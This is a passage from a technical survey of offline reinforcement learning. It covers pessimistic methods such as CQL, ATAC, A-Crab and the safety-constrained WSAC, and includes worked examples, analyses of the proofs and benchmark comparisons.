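The robot from the first section has 400 recorded passes on the left (action A) and 4 on the right (action B). If a clean pass earns a reward of 1, the mean rewards are 0.92 for A and 1 for B. A policy that always goes right takes B 101 times as often as it appears in the data, so with $\kappa=0.01$ the estimate for B drops from 1 to 0. A policy that always goes left takes A only 1.01 times as often as it appears in the data, so the estimate for A stays at 0.92. The actor therefore picks A.

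B would stay ahead with any $\kappa$ below about 0.0008. The penalty depends on B's share of the data, not on the number of trials, so it would be the same with 40,000 passes on the left and 400 on the right, although B would then be far better tested. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough $\kappa$ keeps the policy's estimated value below its true value, and that the necessary $\kappa$ shrinks as data accumulate. But the necessary $\kappa$ also depends on how noisy the rewards and transitions are, which engineers don't usually know.

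The main proofs assume the critic can store a separate value for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions and, under an approximation, to neural networks. They tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. CQL was about as good as earlier methods when a single policy had collected the data, and much better when the data came from a mixture of policies. On data from a random policy and an expert policy controlling a one-legged hopping robot, CQL scored 110.5, while no other method exceeded 11.1.

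### The lowest value that fits the data

A penalty at every state can be too pessimistic over a long task. Suppose a method subtracts 0.01 at each of the 50 steps on the robot's route. With $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers the value at the start by about 0.4, even if the data show that the values at all 50 steps can't be too high at once.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only once, at the starting state $s_0$. They choose a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions in advance. For each policy, they keep the candidates that have a small Bellman error on the data, meaning that each value roughly equals the reward plus the discounted value at the next state. Of these, they take the one with the lowest value at the start:

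$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi}} f(s_0,\pi),$$

where $\mathcal F_\pi$ is the set of candidates that remain and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a)$ when $\pi$ picks the action. A low value at the start must now be consistent with the values further along the route, so unrelated penalties can't add up.

If the true Q-function of every policy remains after the selection, the minimum for each policy never exceeds that policy's true value. By the decomposition in the first section, the loss is at most the amount by which the minimum underestimates the best policy's value. Xie and colleagues show that this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, for any comparison policy that the data cover well.

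The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that $\mathcal F$ contains a good approximation to the Q-function of every candidate policy. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any function in $\mathcal F$, the reward plus the discounted next value computed from that function must also be close to a function in $\mathcal F$. Completeness is awkward because adding functions to a class can break it.

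The method is also impractical as written because it requires searching over all policies and finding the set of functions that meet the Bellman error limit for each. Xie and colleagues give a second version that replaces this hard limit with a penalty, but its proven rate is only $N^{-1/5}$.

### Pessimism relative to the behaviour policy

The method of Xie and colleagues uses absolute pessimism, which means it judges each policy by the lowest value the policy might have. The alternative is to judge a policy by the lowest possible *difference* between its value and the behaviour policy's value.

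Absolute and relative pessimism can lead to different choices. Suppose an operator nearly always chose action A, whose rewards vary so much that its true value could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. The data put action C's value between 0.5 and 0.6. Under absolute pessimism, the learner picks C because its lowest plausible value is higher. But if A is worth 0.9 and C only 0.5, the new policy is about 0.4 worse than the operator's. Under relative pessimism, the learner stays with A because matching the operator's policy can't make it perform worse than the operator.

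Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into an algorithm called ATAC. Let $J(\pi)$ be the discounted value of policy $\pi$ from the start of the task, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it is an average reward per step. Write $\mu$ both for the behaviour policy and for the distribution of states and actions in its data. The relative value of a policy under a candidate function $f$ is

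$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big].$$

This compares the action that $\pi$ would take with the recorded one, at states from the dataset. If $f$ is the true Q-function $Q^\pi$, then $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,Q^\pi)$ is exactly $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$. For each policy, ATAC's critic chooses $f^\pi$, the function in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest total

$$\beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f)+\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f),$$

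where $\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f)$ is the mean squared Bellman error and $\beta\ge0$ sets how much it counts. This function makes the policy look as bad as possible next to the behaviour policy, while roughly fitting the data. The actor then chooses the policy with the highest $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi)$, which is the one that does best against its own critic.

With unlimited data, the chosen policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every $\beta$. The critic chooses the function with the lowest total, and the true Q-function has no Bellman error, so $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi)\le J(\pi)-J(\mu)$. For the behaviour policy, $\mathcal L_\mu$ is zero for every function. Since the actor could have chosen that policy, the policy it does choose must have a relative value of at least zero. This argument requires realisability and a set of candidate policies that includes the behaviour policy.

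CQL's critic also compares the policy with the data, but Cheng and colleagues point out that CQL's actor and critic do not share an objective. CQL therefore lacks a guarantee that holds for every penalty weight.

### Importance weights and coverage

No algorithm can judge a policy whose states and actions are missing from the data. To measure how much is missing, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. The marginalised importance weight is

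$$w^\pi(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If the robot would spend 6% of its time under the new policy in a situation that makes up 2% of the data, the weight for that situation is 3. Multiplying each observation by its weight turns an average over the data into an average over the new policy's visits. "Marginalised" means that each weight applies to a single state and action. The older approach weights a whole trajectory by multiplying together the ratios of action probabilities at every step, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

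Concentrability summarises these weights in one number. There are three common versions:

$$C_\infty=\max_{s,a}w^\pi(s,a),\qquad C_2=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^\pi(s,a)^2\big]},\qquad C_{\text{Bellman}}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\mathcal T^\pi f$ is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of $f$ at the next state, so $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ is the Bellman error. The first measure is the largest weight on any state-action pair. The square of the second is the average weight over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. The third, which Xie and colleagues introduced, is how much larger a function's squared Bellman error can be under the new policy than in the data.

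Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two actions. The behaviour policy takes the second action with probability $\epsilon^2$ and the new policy takes it with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$:

| | Share of data | New policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 99.99% | 99% | 0.990 |
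| Second action | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The worst-case measure is 100. The averaged measure is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.990+0.01\times100}\approx1.41$, regardless of the function class $\mathcal F$. The Bellman measure is 100 if some function in $\mathcal F$ is wrong only about the second action, and 1 if every function has the same error on both actions. Zhu and colleagues show that the Bellman measure approaches the worst case as the class gets richer.

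The low average is justified here because the new policy rarely uses the second action. In a dataset of 10,000 steps, that action appears once on average, and about 37% of such datasets don't contain it at all. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a completely wrong estimate of the action's reward changes the estimate of the policy's value by at most 0.01. A policy that always took the second action would have a worst-case weight of 10,000 and an averaged measure of 100.

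This reasoning is less comforting for safety. If the rare action leads to a crash, an error of 0.01 in the average reward can hide a crash in one out of a hundred decisions.

CQL's penalty already includes the averaged measure. In a one-step problem, the total penalty on a policy is $\kappa(C_2^2-1)$, which is larger for policies that the data cover poorly on average.

### The A-Crab algorithm

Zhu and colleagues keep ATAC's structure but replace the squared Bellman error with a weighted average. Their algorithm, A-Crab (Actor-Critic Regularized by Average Bellman error), takes the dataset, the function class $\mathcal F$, a class $\mathcal W$ of candidate weights and the number of rounds $K$. The class $\mathcal W$ always includes the constant weight 1. It then proceeds as follows:

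1. Start with a policy $\pi_1$ that picks every action with equal probability.
2. In round $k$, the critic chooses the function $f_k$ in $\mathcal F$ that minimises $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(\pi_k,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\pi_k,f)$. The subscript $\mathcal D$ means that averages over the dataset replace the expectations.
3. The actor raises the probability of actions that $f_k$ values highly, which gives $\pi_{k+1}$.
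4. After $K$ rounds, return a mixture $\bar\pi$, which picks one of the $K$ policies at random.

The new Bellman term in step 2 is

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(\pi,f)=\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(s_i,a_i)\big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)\big)\right|.$$

The maximum over weights is necessary because errors of opposite sign cancel in a plain average. Suppose $f$ is 0.2 too high in the left half of the room and 0.2 too low in the right half, and each half makes up half the data. The plain average of the errors is 0. A weight of 2 on the left and 0 on the right gives an average of 0.2, so the maximum reveals the error if $\mathcal W$ contains this weight.

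Step 3 has to be gradual. If the actor switched completely to the action with the highest value under the latest critic, the next critic could lower that value, and the actor and critic could keep cycling. The standard rule multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta f_k(s,a))$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two actions, values between 0 and 1 and 100 rounds, the recommended $\eta$ is about 0.059. If one action's estimated value is 1 and the other's is 0 in every round, the odds of choosing the first grow by about 6% per round, or by a factor of about 360 over all 100 rounds.

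Such an update is called no-regret because the average advantage of any fixed alternative policy over the actor's choices, measured by the critics' functions, goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if each critic chooses the function that is worst for the actor.

### Why a squared error is biased and an averaged one is not

A recorded reward is one random sample from the rewards an action could earn. Suppose an action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. A value function that correctly predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 on every observation, so its mean squared error is 0.25 however many observations there are. Before squaring, the errors are $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and their average approaches zero as observations accumulate.

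A constant excess of 0.25 would be harmless, because it would be the same for every function. In tasks with several steps it varies with the function, because the target includes the function's own value at the next state. Suppose the robot moves from the door to the left or right side of a room with equal probability, then earns 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Ignore discounting, and let half of the data come from the door and a quarter from each side:

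| Values for door, left, right | Mean squared error | Largest average error at any one place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (correct) | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A critic trained to minimise the squared error learns the second row, because bringing the two sides closer together makes the target at the door less variable. More data don't correct this bias. Two independent next states for each recorded step would remove it, but a log contains only one.

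ATAC's theoretical version subtracts an estimate of the excess, which is the squared error of the function $g$ in $\mathcal F$ that best predicts the same targets. In the example, the correct function then scores 0 and the other 0.031. But this only works if $\mathcal F$ contains a good predictor of the targets for every $f$, so ATAC needs completeness, which A-Crab does not require.

Zhu and colleagues call the averaged error unbiased because it involves no non-linear step. This is exactly true for each weight separately, but taking the absolute value and the maximum over weights makes the estimate too high on average. If $\mathcal W$ is limited in size, this excess shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt N$.

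### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem compares A-Crab's output $\bar\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ whose weight $w^\pi$ is in $\mathcal W$. With $\beta=2$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi)\ \le\ O\left(V C\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}+\frac{V B L}{N}+C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}\right)+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}},\qquad L=\log\frac{|\mathcal F||\Pi||\mathcal W|}{\delta}.$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible value, $C$ is an upper bound on $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal W$, and $B$ is the largest weight that any function in $\mathcal W$ assigns. $\Pi$ is the class of candidate policies, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is the mean squared error from imperfect realisability, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the actor's average regret. The theorem assumes that the recorded steps are drawn independently from the behaviour policy's visits, although steps in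 a real log come in sequences.

The main term depends on the averaged measure $C$, but the second term still depends on the worst-case weight $B$. The second term shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/N$. In the two-action example, however, $B$ is at least 100, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger until $N$ exceeds about $5{,}000\,L$.

For the proof, suppose realisability is exact. For any function $f$, and for the policy $\pi_k$ in round $k$, the loss $J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)$ is exactly the sum of four terms:

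$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f-\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f]}_{\text{(a)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f-f]}_{\text{(b)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,\pi)-f(s,\pi_k)]}_{\text{(c)}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L_\mu(\pi_k,f)-\mathcal L_\mu(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k})}_{\text{(d)}}.$$

When $f=f_k$, the critic's choice, term (a) is the average Bellman error over the data. It is at most $\mathcal E_\mu(\pi_k,f_k)$ because $\mathcal W$ contains the constant weight 1. Term (b) is the average Bellman error over the comparison policy's visits. Reweighting the data by $w^\pi$ gives the same average, so if $w^\pi$ is in $\mathcal W$, term (b) is also at most $\mathcal E_\mu(\pi_k,f_k)$. Term (c) is the actor's regret, which averages to $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ over the rounds.

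That leaves (d). The critic chose $f_k$ to minimise $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}+2\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}$, so this objective is no larger at $f_k$ than at the true Q-function $Q^{\pi_k}$, whose Bellman term is zero apart from sampling error. Hence $\mathcal L(\pi_k,f_k)+2\mathcal E(\pi_k,f_k)\le\mathcal L(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k})$ up to sampling error, so (a), (b) and (d) sum to at most that error. The critic uses $\beta=2$ because bounding (a) and (b) takes one copy of the Bellman term each.

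The comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal or known in advance, but the theorem applies to it only if its weight is in $\mathcal W$. Engineers have to choose $\mathcal W$ without knowing which policies are good.

Realisability also never holds exactly. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the loss grows in proportion to the root-mean-square error $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}$. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the dependence on error can be worse under a different assumption. They study linear functions and require only that the reward plus the best next value be within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. Their actor-critic runs in polynomial time and needs the data to cover only the comparison policy, but its loss grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.01 can lead to a loss of around 0.1. They prove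 that no offline algorithm can avoid this in general, whereas online algorithms can achieve a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their counterexample doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' bound, because it violates the assumption that every policy's Q-function is in the class.

### Why ATAC's guarantee is slower

Cheng and colleagues prove that ATAC's loss shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ when $\beta$ grows as $N^{2/3}$. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which ATAC cannot improve on this rate with the same $\beta$, even if realisability and completeness hold.

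In an example with $N=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta=10{,}000$, the first action always earns 0.51. The second earns 0 or 1 with equal probability and makes up 1% of the data. The class $\mathcal F$ contains two functions, one with the correct values (0.51 and 0.50) and one that assigns 0.52 to the second action. For the policy that always takes the second action, pessimism favours the correct function by about 0.02.

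Now suppose chance raises the second action's mean over its 10,000 trials to 0.52. The correct function's mean squared error is then higher by $0.01\times0.02^2=0.000004$. Multiplied by $\beta$, this is 0.04, which outweighs the 0.02. The critic selects the wrong function, the actor chooses the wrong action, and the loss is 0.01, or $N^{-1/3}$. The optimal rate would give a loss on the order of 0.001.

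A-Crab avoids the mistake if $\mathcal W$ contains only the constant weight and the weight for always taking the first action. The correct function's average error is then at most 0.0002, which adds at most 0.0004 to its total. But if $\mathcal W$ also contains the weight for always taking the second action, which is 100 on that action, the penalty is $2\times0.01\times100\times0.02=0.04$ and A-Crab makes the same mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because $C$ then rises to 10. The faster rate therefore depends on leaving the weights of poorly covered policies out of $\mathcal W$.

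The proof requires the second action's mean to be four standard deviations too high, which happens in about one dataset in 30,000. Three standard deviations are enough, which happens in about one in 700. Zhu and colleagues correctly call this probability constant, since it doesn't fall as $N$ grows, and different constants can make the failure more common and the loss smaller. The construction works only if $\beta$ grows faster than $\sqrt N$, so it doesn't rule out a better rate for ATAC with a smaller $\beta$.

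### Robust policy improvement

If the comparison policy is the behaviour policy, terms (a) and (b) in the proof cancel exactly, so it doesn't matter whether the critic's function has a small Bellman error. This gives robust policy improvement, which means that for a wide range of $\beta$, the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, apart from an error that vanishes as the data grow.

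With $\beta=0$, the critic ignores the rewards and the actor imitates the behaviour policy. Absolute pessimism has no such starting point, because a critic that ignores the rewards can give every policy the lowest possible value. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at $\beta=0$ and raising it until performance drops. In one of their tests on the hopping robot, ATAC outperformed the behaviour policy for $\beta$ anywhere between 0.01 and 10, while absolute pessimism did so only within a narrow range.

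A-Crab also has this property, but over a smaller range. Its bound on the shortfall scales as $\beta/\sqrt N$, while ATAC's scales as $1/\sqrt N+\beta/N$. With a million observations and $\beta=1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, ATAC's bound is about 0.002. A-Crab's is about 1, which is no guarantee if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In theory, A-Crab users have little reason to choose a large $\beta$, since $\beta=2$ is enough for the main theorem.

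The property fails if the behaviour policy isn't among the candidate policies. D4RL includes demonstrations by people controlling a robotic hand. When the task was to move a ball to a target, the demonstrations scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. None of the offline algorithms in Cheng and colleagues' comparison matched the people on these datasets. Cheng and colleagues suspect that human behaviour depends on more than the current state, so none of the candidate policies can reproduce it.

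"No worse" here means no worse in reward. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving, a shortcut close to the obstacle counts as an improvement on a careful operator's detour, even if the robot collides on the way.

### The regulariser in the code

The maximum over weights is hard to compute for a neural network, so Zhu and colleagues replace it in their experiments. They let $\mathcal W$ contain every function with values between 0 and a constant $C_\infty$, which engineers choose. Write $z_i=f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)$ for the error at step $i$, and $(z)_+$ for its positive part, which is $z$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If no state and action occur twice, the best weight is $C_\infty$ wherever the error has one sign and 0 elsewhere. The Bellman term becomes

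$$C_\infty\max\left\{\frac1N\sum_i(z_i)_+,\ \frac1N\sum_i(-z_i)_+\right\}.$$

This is easy to compute, but it brings back a bias. In the analysed version, the weights depend only on the state and action and come from a limited class, so they can't adapt to the noise in each observation. Here, each observation effectively gets its own weight, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel. For the action that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct value of 0.5 gives a term of $0.25\,C_\infty$, however large the dataset is.

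The bias can also change which function wins. Suppose a reward of 1 comes with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in another, and both states are equally common. With unlimited data:

| Bellman term | Correct values (0.1, 0.9) | Wrong values (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed version, with a weight of 2 on one state and 0 on the other | 0 | 0.1 |
| Positive parts, $C_\infty=1$ | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | 0.10 |

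The positive-part version prefers the wrong values. The squared error gets this example right, although it was wrong in the example with the door.

Zhu and colleagues found that adding a squared error back improved performance, and their final regulariser is the positive-part term plus $\beta/2$ times a squared Bellman error. They suggest that the two complement each other because one is easier to optimise and the other statistically better. But the positive-part term isn't the one with the optimal rate, and the squared error is what they removed from ATAC. The code follows ATAC's practical version, which averages two squared errors instead of subtracting the excess as ATAC's theory does. One uses the critic's current values in the target and has the bias from the door example. The other uses a delayed copy of the critic, whose values are fixed during the update, so the noise adds the same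 amount for every function.

The theorem doesn't apply to the program that Zhu and colleagues tested, because the class of all weights up to $C_\infty$ is too large for its sampling error to shrink as the theorem requires. The class also includes the constant weight $C_\infty$, so the averaged measure $C$ is no smaller than the worst case.

### Results on the benchmark

Cheng and colleagues directly compared relative and absolute pessimism by testing ATAC against a variant that differs only in the critic's objective. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each and took the median final score over ten random seeds. Their CQL scores come from published results.

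| Dataset | Behaviour policy | CQL | Absolute pessimism | ATAC (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 86.6 | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.0 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 62.4 | 39.7 | 94.8 |
| Walker, medium, replayed training data | 14.8 | 32.6 | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

On the two datasets that mix a mediocre policy with an expert, absolute pessimism performed worse than the behaviour policy even after tuning, while ATAC performed much better than it. On other datasets the two methods were close, and absolute pessimism sometimes did better. CQL did far better on the random HalfCheetah data, where Cheng and colleagues found that ATAC's learning rate was too low for it to converge.

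Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each dataset by running policies in the simulator, so the scores don't come from purely offline learning. Someone with only logged data and a real robot would have to choose $\beta$ without those trials or run them on the robot.

Zhu and colleagues compared A-Crab with ATAC on twelve of these datasets, covering three simulated robots, with eight random seeds for each algorithm. They report that A-Crab's returns varied less between seeds in most settings and were also higher in several, including the random Walker data and the mixed medium and expert Hopper data. But they chose $C_\infty$ for each dataset from eight values between 1 and 200, while ATAC kept its existing settings. Picking the best of eight gives A-Crab an advantage even if the new term has no effect, through the same selection effect that favours rarely tried actions.

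The benchmark isn't a good test of the theory either. The simulated robots move deterministically, so the only randomness in the target comes from the policy's choice of action. Using a squared error instead of an averaged one therefore adds little bias in these tasks. A-Crab's better results may come from more stable training rather than a faster statistical rate.

These comparisons are now several years old. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) return to CQL's approach but compute targets from several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's value. They report consistently and significantly higher D4RL scores than existing single-step methods, and prove that their policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. The older ideas are still used as components. For example,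 *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from human preferences between recorded trajectories, uses Xie and colleagues' Bellman-consistent pessimism as its underlying algorithm.

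## How is a safety constraint added to offline learning?

None of the algorithms in the previous section penalises a collision. The simplest way to add a safety constraint is to train a second critic to estimate cost, and have the actor maximise estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within a limit. This method is unreliable when data are sparse, because the critics can overestimate the reward and underestimate the cost of a policy that the data barely cover.

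Wei and colleagues therefore make both critics pessimistic in WSAC (Weighted Safe Actor-Critic), which extends the relative pessimism of ATAC and A-Crab to cost. In this section, a constraint violation means that a policy's expected cumulative cost exceeds the limit.

### Two critics and a penalty

Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward and average cost per step, with later steps discounted. The constraint is $J_c(\pi)\le0$. To allow contact on up to 2% of steps, designers would subtract 0.02 from every recorded cost.

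For each policy, the reward critic works as in A-Crab. It picks the function $f_r$ that minimises $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f)$, the policy's relative value plus a multiple of the importance-weighted Bellman error. The cost critic picks $f_c$ from a second class of functions to minimise

$$-\lambda\,\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)+\beta\,\hat{\mathcal E}_\mu(\pi,f),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal E}_\mu$ is the same Bellman error with costs in place of rewards and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. Because of the minus sign, this function makes the policy look as costly as possible next to the behaviour policy, while roughly fitting the data. The actor then maximises

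$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_r)-\lambda\big(\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_c)\big)_+.$$

The positive part means that the objective penalises the actor only if its policy has a higher estimated cost than the behaviour policy, and gives no reward for a lower one. With $\lambda=10$, a policy with a relative reward of 0.03 and a relative cost of 0.002 scores $0.03-0.02=0.01$. The behaviour policy always scores 0, so the objective favours the new policy. If the relative cost were 0.004, the score would be $-0.01$ and the objective would favour the behaviour policy.

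The cost critic can assign a high cost to an action with little data, as in the example of 400 recorded passes on the left and 4 clean ones on the right. Suppose the only importance weight is the constant 1, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$. For a policy that always goes right, assigning the right a cost of 1 instead of 0 raises the relative cost by 0.99 but adds only 0.02 to the Bellman penalty, because passes on the right make up 1% of the data. The critic therefore assigns a cost of 1, which strongly pushes the actor to keep going left.

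### Safe relative to what?

Theorem 4.1 covers the ideal case of unlimited data. If both classes contain the true Q-functions and the behaviour policy $\mu$ is among the candidates, then for every $\beta\ge0$ and $\lambda>0$ the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu),\qquad \big(J_c(\hat\pi)\big)_+\le\big(J_c(\mu)\big)_++\frac1\lambda.$$

The proof extends ATAC's. The critics can only make a policy look worse than it is, now in cost as well as reward, and the behaviour policy still scores 0, so the chosen policy's true gain in reward is at least $\lambda$ times its true increase in cost. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gain is at most 1 and the increase in cost is at most $1/\lambda$.

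This guarantee is relative to the behavior of the operator who collected the data. Suppose the designers allow contact on 2% of steps, but the operator touched the obstacle on 5%. Then $J_c(\mu)=0.03$, and with $\lambda=100$ the theorem permits $J_c(\hat\pi)=0.04$, which is contact on 6% of steps, three times the limit. If the operator was instead very careful, WSAC has little scope to use the rest of the budget, even if doing so would bring much more reward, because the penalty starts at the operator's level of cost.

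WSAC can do better than the bound its theorem guarantees. In a small simulated problem with a cost limit of 0.1, Wei and colleagues mixed an optimal policy with a random one to produce behaviour policies of varying quality, and WSAC learned safe policies even from the unsafe mixtures.

Engineers who distrust the operator can supply a separate reference policy, such as an existing controller. If they have none, Wei and colleagues suggest learning one by imitating the data, but this also reproduces the operator's violations.

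### The penalty weight

Theorem 5.2 covers finite data and an arbitrary reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, provided its importance weight is in the class $\mathcal W$. With $\beta=2$, it states that with high probability the output $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_r(\bar\pi)\le\text{error},\qquad J_c(\bar\pi)-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\text{error}+\frac{V_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

The error is the same as in A-Crab's theorem. What is new is the slack $V_{\max}/\lambda$, where $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible value.

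With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}$ is 100, so a slack of 0.01 requires $\lambda=10{,}000$, a hundred times the weight that Theorem 4.1 requires for the same slack. A slack of 0.01 per step adds up to one extra step of contact over the discounted run, so it isn't negligible.

A weight of $\lambda=10{,}000$ is too large for the theorem's proof when $\beta=2$. The appendix proves the reward half of the theorem and says that the cost half follows by a similar argument. In the reward half, as in A-Crab's proof, the two copies of the Bellman error in the critic's objective cancel two other terms. The cost critic's objective multiplies the relative cost by $\lambda$ but still multiplies the Bellman error by 2, so dividing through by $\lambda$ leaves only $2/\lambda$ copies of the Bellman error, or 0.0002 with $\lambda=10{,}000$. The cancellation requires $\beta\ge2\lambda$, so $\lambda$ can be at most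 1 when $\beta=2$. The slack is then at least 100, while the average cost can't exceed 1.

The gap isn't only in the proof, because the stated bound can fail. Suppose there is a single decision with three possible routes, and the cost critic can choose between the correct function and one wrong one:

| Route | Share of data | Correct cost | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's route | 10% | 0 | 1 |
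| Shortcut | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 80% | 0 | −1 |

For a policy that always takes the shortcut, the relative cost is 0.9 under the correct function and 1.6 under the wrong one. The wrong function has a Bellman error of 1, which is detectable with the weight for the reference policy. With $\beta=2$, the critic's totals are $-0.9\lambda$ and $-1.6\lambda+2$, so it picks the wrong function whenever $\lambda$ is above about 2.9. Under that function, the shortcut's cost is no higher than the reference route's, so the actor receives no penalty for taking it. If the shortcut also has the highest reward, the actor takes it every time. The actor's cost is then 1 higher than the reference policy's, while the theorem's bound on the difference is only about $1/\lambda$.

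Setting $\beta=2\lambda$ for the cost critic, or leaving $\lambda$ out of its objective, fixes the argument without changing the statistical rate. In the example, the totals become $-0.9\lambda$ and $0.4\lambda$, and the critic selects the correct function. No fix is needed if the reference policy is the behaviour policy, because the two problematic terms cancel as they do for A-Crab. By Theorem 5.6, which covers this case, the new policy is about as good as the behaviour policy in both reward and cost for a wide range of $\beta$. Wei and colleagues call this result safe robust policy improvement.

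A random reference policy causes a second difficulty. The theoretical algorithm compares each action's estimated cost with the reference policy's average and penalises every action above it. Suppose the reference policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and another with reward 0 and cost $-1$. Its average cost is 0 and its average reward is 0.5, which is the best possible within the limit. For any $\lambda$ above 1, WSAC's actor never takes the first action and gets a reward of 0. This problem doesn't appear in the proof because the proof sets the reference policy's own penalty to zero, which is generally correct only for a policy that doesn't randomise. The formula in Theorem 4.1 and the program that Wei and colleagues tested both average before taking the positive part, so neither has this problem.

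Even with these repairs, a weight of 10,000 makes the actor's penalised values range over about 2 million instead of 100. Under the standard regret bound, the actor would then need about 400 million times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy in reward.

### Why not adjust a price?

Most algorithms for constrained learning don't fix the penalty weight in advance. They treat $\lambda$ as a price on cost and solve

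$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi).$$

The algorithm raises the penalty for unsafe behavior while the current policy exceeds the safety limit and lowers it while the policy is under the limit. Such methods are called primal-dual because they adjust both the policy (the primal variable) and the penalty (the dual variable). The crowd-navigation robot in an earlier section learned this way, but in a simulator, where it could test its current policy against the limit at any time.

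An offline learner has to estimate a policy's safety cost from logged data. During training, the actor may try policies that take actions missing from the log, and the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint is then updated using unreliable cost estimates. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by assuming that the data cover every candidate policy, which is unrealistic for data collected safely.

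Wei and colleagues conjecture that primal-dual methods can't do without this assumption. What they cite in support is a proved theorem about a different problem. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They ask whether a dataset is sufficient if it covers only the equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Their counterexample has two actions for each player. The first player picks a row and wants a high number, and the second picks a column and wants a low one:

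| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data contain every entry except the one at bottom left. The equilibrium is at top left if that entry is 0 and at bottom right if it is 1. The data cover both equilibria, but no algorithm can determine which game the data come from, however many observations there are.

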